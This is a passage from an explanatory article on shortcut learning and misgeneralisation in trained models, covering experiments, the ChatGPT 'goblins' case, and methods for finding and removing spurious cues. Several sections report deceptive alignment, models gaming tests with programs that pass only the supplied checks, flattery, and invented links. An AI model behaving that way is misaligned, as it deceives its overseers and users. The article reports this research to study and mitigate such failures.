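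In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the network later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The colour and the shape always appeared together in training, so whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted.

A system can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. One game rewarded the network for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the network collected them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

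### Goals left over from earlier training

Language models go through several stages of training, so a goal learned in one stage could affect what they learn in the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this in mazes. They trained 12 small networks to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained copies of them to reach a second object. This gave 108 networks in total, which they tested on 276 pairs of objects.

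The networks' choices were fairly consistent. Scores assigned to each object, like chess ratings, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not have them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the second object's new feature gained less value.

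Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum to a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red ring then already has a value of 2, so training on it adds only 1 each to "red" and "ring". The final values are 3 for "red", 2 for "cross" and 1 for "ring". Without the first stage, "ring" would have reached 2, so the effect resembles gradient starvation.

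Training order had a limited effect, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the choices almost as well. The networks generally followed shape more than colour, unlike the network that chose the yellow gem. Brown and Young trained each network only once and used only one kind of network, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to language models.

### Training on one label ruins the other

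With language models, researchers have shown that reinforcement learning can improve performance on one set of questions while destroying it on an identical set with a different label. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model to fail in this way. A policy is a rule for choosing actions or responses, and a conditional policy behaves differently for different kinds of prompt. The researchers put "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before multiple-choice questions and defined two policies:

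| Policy | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

Each response started with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", so the researchers could see which policy the model was following. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach both policies to a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The training data had 375 questions with four responses each, one for every combination of policy and name. After this training, the model used each name about half the time, and its accuracy was about 40% with either name.

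Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name. The model began calling itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

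A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is a fixed set of policies and training changes only how often it uses each one. Policy *i* has a share *w*<sub>i</sub>, which depends on an adjustable score η<sub>i</sub>:

*w*<sub>i</sub> = exp(η<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(η<sub>j</sub>)

If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the policy's average reward on the training questions and *r̄* is the average for the whole mixture, the score changes at the rate

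dη<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *w*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*)

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on questions labelled A, Bob earns 0, and each has a share of one half. The average is then 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Their behavior on questions labelled B does not affect these rates.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the share of any policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, one that started with a larger share extends its lead over those that started with a smaller one. This second result suggests that reinforcement learning could strengthen a small initial preference for a shortcut if the shortcut and the intended rule earn the same reward in training. A real model can also change the policies themselves, which this calculation leaves out.

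The effect also appeared in a larger model and without artificial labels. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% with the trained label and fell from 44% to zero with the other label. Another test replaced the labels with two different question sets, so the model had to recognise the set from its content and format. Training on reading-comprehension questions raised accuracy on them from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on the other set fell from 37% to zero.

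The effect did not depend on the names either. In one version, the model reasoned in English under one policy and in Chinese under the other. The reward was for correct answers on B, where the Chinese policy answered, and did not depend on the language. Training still increased the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

### More labels and later years

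Barzdukas and colleagues then used the same method to show two other ways training could fail to carry over. In the first, training leaves out some tasks. They used six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Reinforcement learning on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

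A second experiment imitated a developer who tries to keep a model reliable by regularly retraining it on recent tasks. The researchers labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly used the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions made it use the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and further training on 2026 questions made it use the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round fixed the model's performance on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. None of the three policies answered those questions, so switching between them could not have helped.

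### What an existence proof establishes

The researchers describe their models as deliberately simple and artificial, and offer them as an existence proof. The models are a counterexample to the claim that getting better at the training tasks must improve, or at least not harm, performance on other tasks that need the same ability.

But an existence proof does not show how often something happens. Barzdukas and colleagues taught the model to refuse before reinforcement learning began, and ordinary training may rarely produce policies that divide so neatly. They made the labels, names and refusals more natural one at a time, but found it difficult to make all three more natural at once.

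The experiments also don't show that the model had a goal. The researchers were partly motivated by deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a model behaves well in training to avoid being changed, then pursues other aims after release. Their models behave similarly without any planning. A model that has learned to refuse questions with a certain label can follow that rule without pursuing a goal.

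### Where the goblins came from

A case from ChatGPT shows that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the situation where it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

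The habit was most common when users had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. ChatGPT therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The playful instructions only partly explained the creature mentions. OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with these words higher. That reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions increased in training with the instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions.

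Reinforcement learning made creature words more frequent, and some of the resulting responses entered the supervised fine-tuning data. Training on those responses could then make the words even more frequent. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

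OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for the reward's role is strong but mostly correlational, since OpenAI does not describe training the same model again without that reward. It is also unclear how much of the later increase came from reused responses.

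OpenAI's model had become more likely to choose certain words, which is not by itself a goal. The CoinRun network, by contrast, reached the end of levels it had never seen and found a way past whatever was in between. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model steered conversations towards goblins or tried other ways to mention them when one failed. Within the Nerdy personality, the habit was also not misgeneralisation, because the reward did favour those words. Its spread to responses where the reward did not apply resembles a shortcut.

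### Does reinforcement learning remove shortcuts or strengthen them?

Despite these cases, reinforcement learning may not be especially prone to shortcuts. The influential paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) argued that it generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), based on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, a model has to combine four card values to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules as well, while SFT did not. The model still needed some SFT before reinforcement learning, to make the format of its answers stable.

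Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to prompts that never varied. They fine-tuned models on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In the Sokoban training prompts, the allowed moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, success usually fell to nearly zero as training continued.

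To find out why, the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, the models then did almost as well as on the original prompts. They could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been the same in every training example. Lin and colleagues then gave the four moves new random names in each example and stated them in the prompt. Models trained this way did much better with unfamiliar names.

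Varied prompts were not enough for harder puzzles, such as those with more boxes, but adding worked reasoning to the examples helped. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. However, the worked reasoning came from a model already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so developers may still need reinforcement learning.

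Later work also suggests that the result of the original comparison depended on its conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* did not use long worked reasoning, and that another study with a similar conclusion trained only briefly. In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the amount of data explains much of the difference in Qwen models. Supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of generated responses, and better when its examples also came from a careful mixture of sources.

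Other results still favour reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning on legal translation, and cites a medical study in which it was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar questions. The training method evidently matters, but much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage can come from the data.

Most of these studies test new rules or harder tasks, not a known shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples. It compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked good or bad. The table shows average accuracy for three Llama models in four of the nine tests, first with the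 patterns in 10% of examples and then in 90%.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right solutions contain certain common words | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Maths: all right answers are between 1 and 5 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Documents: right answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
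| Documents: the preferred response is always "no answer" | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.20 |

The preference methods were more accurate in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents, but its accuracy fell more when the pattern became common. This may be partly because it went through the data three times with larger steps, while the other methods went through it once. All three methods learned from fixed sets of responses, so the study does not test reinforcement learning in which a model tries out its own responses.

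*Spurious Tool Use* shows that reinforcement learning can create a shortcut. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web-index reference. After training, adding the tag to grade-school mathematics problems raised the share on which the model searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a useless search did not lower it if the answer was still right.

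The model had learned to answer the factual questions well but had made little progress on the mathematics, which may explain why code-related tags in the mathematics problems had little effect. Moving the code tags to the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A tag therefore seems to become a strong cue when the model has learned to use the tool and the tag's meaning fits that tool.

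The strength of the correlation also mattered. One cue was an instruction about answer tags. When 80% of the training examples with this cue were factual questions, needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 11.7 percentage points, but there was no rise when the share was 70%. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

They then changed the reward so that a judge model deducted half a point for every unnecessary tool call. This almost eliminated the needless searches without reducing accuracy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers did not stop Tülu 3 from inventing the output of Python code. The new reward differed in penalising the shortcut directly, even when the final answer was right.

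## How can shortcuts be found and removed?

The remedy for a shortcut depends on what the developer knows and can still change. A developer who suspects that a model follows the topic of a request instead of the task can add training examples of the missing combinations, such as requests to translate contracts. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular cue has to search for it first. If the data can't be changed, the developer can only modify the training prompts or adjust the finished model's answers.

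### Searching for an unknown cue

SURF and TURF, the tools for chat models described earlier, start from a model's bad responses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from the training data of a text classifier. Their program works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
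2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that occur unusually often with one label. The program repeats the test on examples it had set aside.
4. The program checks counterexamples, which contain the pattern but have a different label. It keeps the pattern if the trained classifier still predicts the associated label too often.
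5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

On the inference dataset MNLI, GPT-4o generated 625 candidate patterns. The program selected ten and confirmed nine of them as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When edits left the premise and hypothesis with at most two words in common, BERT's probability for entailment fell by 15 points. This agrees with the earlier work on MNLI, although GPT-4o's training data may have described these cues.

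A test on film reviews checked whether the last step could also reject patterns. Words such as "terrible" correlate strongly with negative reviews, but they are valid cues because they express the reviewer's opinion. The program tested 13 such patterns in two datasets and confirmed none as shortcuts.

One run costs about $9.54 in fees for the two language models, most of it for the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the right answer and 98 removed the pattern. Many edits removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

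A negative result can also be misleading when the test uses few examples. The pattern with the strongest correlation combined words such as "always" in the premise with words such as "never" in the hypothesis. UNMASK did not confirm it for either model, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models probably do not use it. But the average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as some confirmed effects. With only 27 usable edits, the test had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect that size.

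UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. It would probably find a shortcut based on the word "contract" but not one based on the subject of law.

### Describing the data with a model's own features

Sparse autoencoders can detect broader properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as dogs or an academic tone. A language model describes each feature after reading passages that do and do not activate it.

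Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used these features to search datasets for unexpected correlations. They ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 described features it activated. For each pair of features *i* and *j*, they then calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[p(*i*, *j*) / (p(*i*) p(*j*))] / (−log p(*i*, *j*))

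Here p(*i*) is the share of texts with feature *i*, and p(*i*, *j*) is the share with both. The value is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The researchers kept only pairs of features with dissimilar descriptions, to filter out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

A test of the method added ten texts with an artificial correlation, such as Croatian text written with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

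The formula explains why so few examples can be enough. If two features occur in the same ten texts out of 1,000 and nowhere else, the NPMI is log(0.01/0.0001) / (−log 0.01), which is 1. But two features that occur only in the same single text also score 1, so someone still has to read the texts that produced each high score.

In 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples, the method linked mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt with "hope" in the response. This led the researchers to the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Murray and colleagues also studied. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data. Tülu 3 had also learned to use it when answering some coding questions with several parts and a named character.

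The method's cost depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues found that describing how datasets differ cost two to eight times as much with language models alone as with this method.

Bhalla and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to preference data and grouped related features. To predict what a model would learn, they measured which groups were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes for widespread behaviours, but only 58% for behaviours tied to one kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

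The narrower search still found problems that a general audit could miss. In the Dolci dataset, some preferred responses flattered users who proposed speculative physics, and others added links to sensitive advice. The researchers inspected the links that the trained model produced and found that almost all were invented.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

Once a developer knows the cue, the most direct remedy is to add counterexamples. This worked for Tülu 3's false denials, and ten counterexamples among 10,000 examples are sometimes enough for a pretrained model. If new counterexamples are hard to obtain, the developer can give more weight to the existing ones.

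Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss for one example is −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer. Suppose the training data contain 500 requests to translate recipes, 500 to summarise contracts, five to summarise recipes and five to translate contracts. One model chooses the task from the topic with 99% confidence. Another chooses it from the verb but has learned that cue less well, so it gives the right task a probability of 90%.

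| | Loss in the two cells of 500 | Loss in the two cells of 5 | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic rule, 99% confident | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 | 4.61 |
| Verb rule, 90% confident | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The average loss favours the topic rule, because only ten of the 1,010 requests contradict it. The worst-group loss strongly favours the verb rule.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on the worst-group loss directly. If *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the average loss in group *g* for a model with parameters θ, its objective is

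min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ)

During training, the algorithm increases the weight of groups with a high loss, so the developer has to know which group each training example belongs to.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared group DRO with other methods on BERT. On MNLI, group DRO raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.5% on a test set where the shortcuts fail, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.3%. On FDCL18, a text-classification dataset, it raised accuracy on the minority examples from 35.6% to 57.3%, but average accuracy fell further, from 81.3% to 76.2%.

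InterpoLL needs no group labels. It first trains a small model, which tends to rely on shortcuts, and treats the examples this model gets wrong as the minority. When the main model trains on a majority example, InterpoLL mixes in up to 50% of the internal representation of a minority example with the same label. This weakens the shortcut without changing the right answer. On FDCL18, minority accuracy was 61.2% and average accuracy was 78.8%.

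Another method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only a model's final layer on balanced groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had found to define these groups automatically. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, this raised BERT's accuracy on its worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above a published result with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

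The best method differed between tasks. Retraining the final layer did not help on MNLI, where the largest gain came from reweighting the examples and combining BERT with a simple model that used only the shortcuts, so that BERT was less likely to learn them. Together, these changes raised BERT's score on HANS, the test set for overlap shortcuts, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

A developer can also balance the data by deleting examples, but in the grid this would remove 990 of the 1,010 requests to leave five per cell. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025) reports that such large cuts may be unnecessary, because models learn a spurious feature mostly from a handful of the examples that contain it. Its method finds and removes small subsets that include these examples, without information about which examples have the feature.

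### When a model memorises the exceptions

Reweighting can fail if the model memorises the rare examples. Giving five contracts 100 times as much weight doesn't add any new contracts, so the model can still follow the topic and memorise the ten exceptions. Its loss is then low in all four cells, and you can't detect the problem even from the worst-group loss.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, analyse a simple linear classifier trained on data with a strong spurious cue and a weaker intended one. If the inputs contain only these two cues, the classifier has to learn the intended one to fit the exceptions, which are the training examples where the spurious cue is wrong. If each input also contains enough random detail to identify it, the classifier uses this detail to memorise the exceptions. Both classifiers get every training example right, but on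 new examples the first is almost always right, while the second almost always follows the spurious cue. The proof assumes very large datasets and a spurious cue that is much stronger than the random details.

Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions from models that have not seen the example in question. Two networks each train on half of the data and predict the labels of the other half. If these networks follow the topic, they will be wrong about the exceptions, because they cannot have memorised them. MAT adds the logarithm of these held-out probabilities to the main model's scores during training:

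loss = −log softmax(*f*(*x*) + log *p*<sub>held-out</sub>(· | *x*))<sub>y</sub>

Here *f*(*x*) contains the main model's score for each label, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and *y* is the correct label. A calibration step first adjusts the held-out probabilities to match how often such predictions are correct.

The two-weight classifier from earlier shows the effect on the grid of recipes and contracts. Suppose verb and topic are equally strong cues and both weights start at zero. In ordinary training, the initial error is one half for every request. The exceptions reduce the total push on the topic weight to 500 − 5 = 495 and raise the push on the verb weight to 500 + 5 = 505, so the classifier first learns both cues almost equally.

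With MAT, held-out models that follow the topic assign the usual task a probability of 500/505, or 100/101. The initial error is therefore 1/101 for each of the 1,000 ordinary requests and 100/101 for each of the ten exceptions, so each group's total push is now about 9.9. These pushes cancel on the topic weight but add up to 19.8 on the verb weight, so the classifier learns only the verb at the start of training.

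The next table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy in Bayat and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.2% / 86.5% | 90.4% / 88.1% |
| MNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 80.6% / 73.4% | 79.4% / 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.2% / 73.8% | 84.3% / 74.0% |

MAT did about as well as group DRO without using group labels in training, but the researchers still used those labels to choose the best version of each model. When they used no group labels at all, MAT's worst-group accuracy was 73.0% on MNLI but only 68.1% on CivilComments, where ordinary training reached 67.2%.

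### Changing the training prompt

A developer who has to train on flawed data because better data would cost too much can still change the prompts. For example, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it in the contests among 37 features.

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs, and changed the training prompts to request such programs. The trained model was less likely to cheat when later prompts did not include this request. Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the skills the training was meant to teach.

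According to Bhalla and colleagues, the instruction can account for the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of cheating, a cheating example produces a training error of 0.9, but if the instruction raises that chance to 90%, the error falls to 0.1. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts work better when they elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training.

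Such a prompt can be hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many prompts failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the model refused. Bhalla and colleagues also tried inoculation to stop preference training from weakening a model's refusals, but could not get consistent improvements.

A more serious side effect is that the inoculation prompt can become a cue. In a different paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues studied models that behave badly on unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced this behaviour in standard tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still behaved badly under various other system prompts, some of them harmless.

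*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same problem when it used an invented "quarantine" token instead of an ordinary instruction. The model's misalignment score on prompts similar to its training data was 0.21 by default, but 0.51 when the system prompt mentioned quarantine and 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. Prompts that negated the instruction often still triggered the bad behaviour. The model had therefore learned a shortcut, responding to the token more than to its meaning.

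Developers can limit inoculation to the examples that need it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested the effects of mistakes in this selection. When some bad examples were missed, the unwanted behaviour appeared in ordinary responses, while wrongly selecting good examples had comparatively little effect. It is therefore better for a filter to flag too many examples than too few.

### Correcting a finished model

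Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without further training by adding a vector to its activations while it processes a prompt. Most versions need pairs of examples that differ in the cue, so the developer must already know the cue.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) propose a correction that does not need this knowledge. Despite its name, their method changes the scores of the possible answers rather than the activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Changing a single word that indicated the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7–53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

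For each document, the method calculates how strongly the model would favour "yes" over "no" if it answered from an early layer, and again from the last layer. It then follows three rules:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has clearly grown, it pushes towards that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

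A push changes the margin between the two answers from *m* to *m* + 2α*e*. Here α sets the strength of the push, and *e* is the early margin, with its sign reversed under the second rule. With an early margin of 1 and α = 0.5, a push towards "yes" adds 1 to the final margin.

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its right answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the right answers wrong. Two activation-steering methods made almost no net difference, although they used 30% of the documents for training.

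Dependence on gender fell modestly, from 25.1% of cases to 21.5%. The improvement was larger for hypertension, from 53.5% to 38.0%, but results got worse for two of the 16 diseases. The method also requires a fixed set of possible answers, so it cannot correct a chat model that writes a summary instead of a translation.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Another approach is to train a model on its own answers, favouring those that stay the same across different samples or wordings. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* applied this to the models that had learned to predict a restaurant review's verdict from mentions of ambiance. Five methods that generate new training answers had no systematic effect on the shortcut, which became weaker in about half of the 173 runs and stronger in the rest.

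Two other methods trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a misleading cue. Training the model to give the same answer to both prompts reduced errors by 13.2 percentage points on average, while training it to have the same activations increased them by 9.5 points. However, neither the improvements nor the declines made up a statistically reliable majority of either method's 20 runs.

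This is unsurprising for the methods that generate new answers, because a model that always follows the ambiance cue is consistent, and its own answers do not provide correctly labelled counterexamples. The same kinds of training often reduced other problems, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but tended to make models agree more with users' mistakes.

### How far can balancing go?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argued in 2022 that developers cannot balance a dataset completely, and that trying to do so can remove useful knowledge. For example, in the balanced short reviews with "good", "bad" and "not", no single word predicts the verdict, but the pair "not good" still does. Balancing the pairs too would mean labelling half of the "not good" reviews positive, which would leave no information about the verdict in the text.

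The second point applies to cues that reflect facts about the world, as in the false hypothesis "The campaign was sentient". Balancing that cue would mean adding examples in which campaigns are sentient.

Removing one cue can also affect others. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods reduced other formatting as well. Behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt were harder to prevent. The researchers targeted four, including flattery about physics and invented links, and achieved a statistically significant reduction only in invented links.

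Rare phrases are a problem for most of these methods, with or without group labels. If a phrase occurs in five positive reviews and no negative ones, the group of negative reviews with that phrase is empty, so Group DRO cannot give it weight. MAT and InterpoLL look for examples that the shortcut gets wrong, but here there are none. The developer has to write negative reviews with the phrase or remove it from the positive ones.

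UNMASK is also unlikely to find the phrase in the first place. It searches a sample of 5,000 examples and requires a pattern to occur at least five times in the 70% of the sample used for the first statistical test. In a dataset as large as MNLI, a phrase would need to occur about 560 times to appear five times there on average.

A developer who already suspects a particular phrase can test it more easily by inserting it into several hundred negative reviews and checking whether the model's predictions change. Yang and colleagues tested their image networks in the same way. Removing the phrase from the five reviews would give only five comparisons, so the result would be much less reliable.
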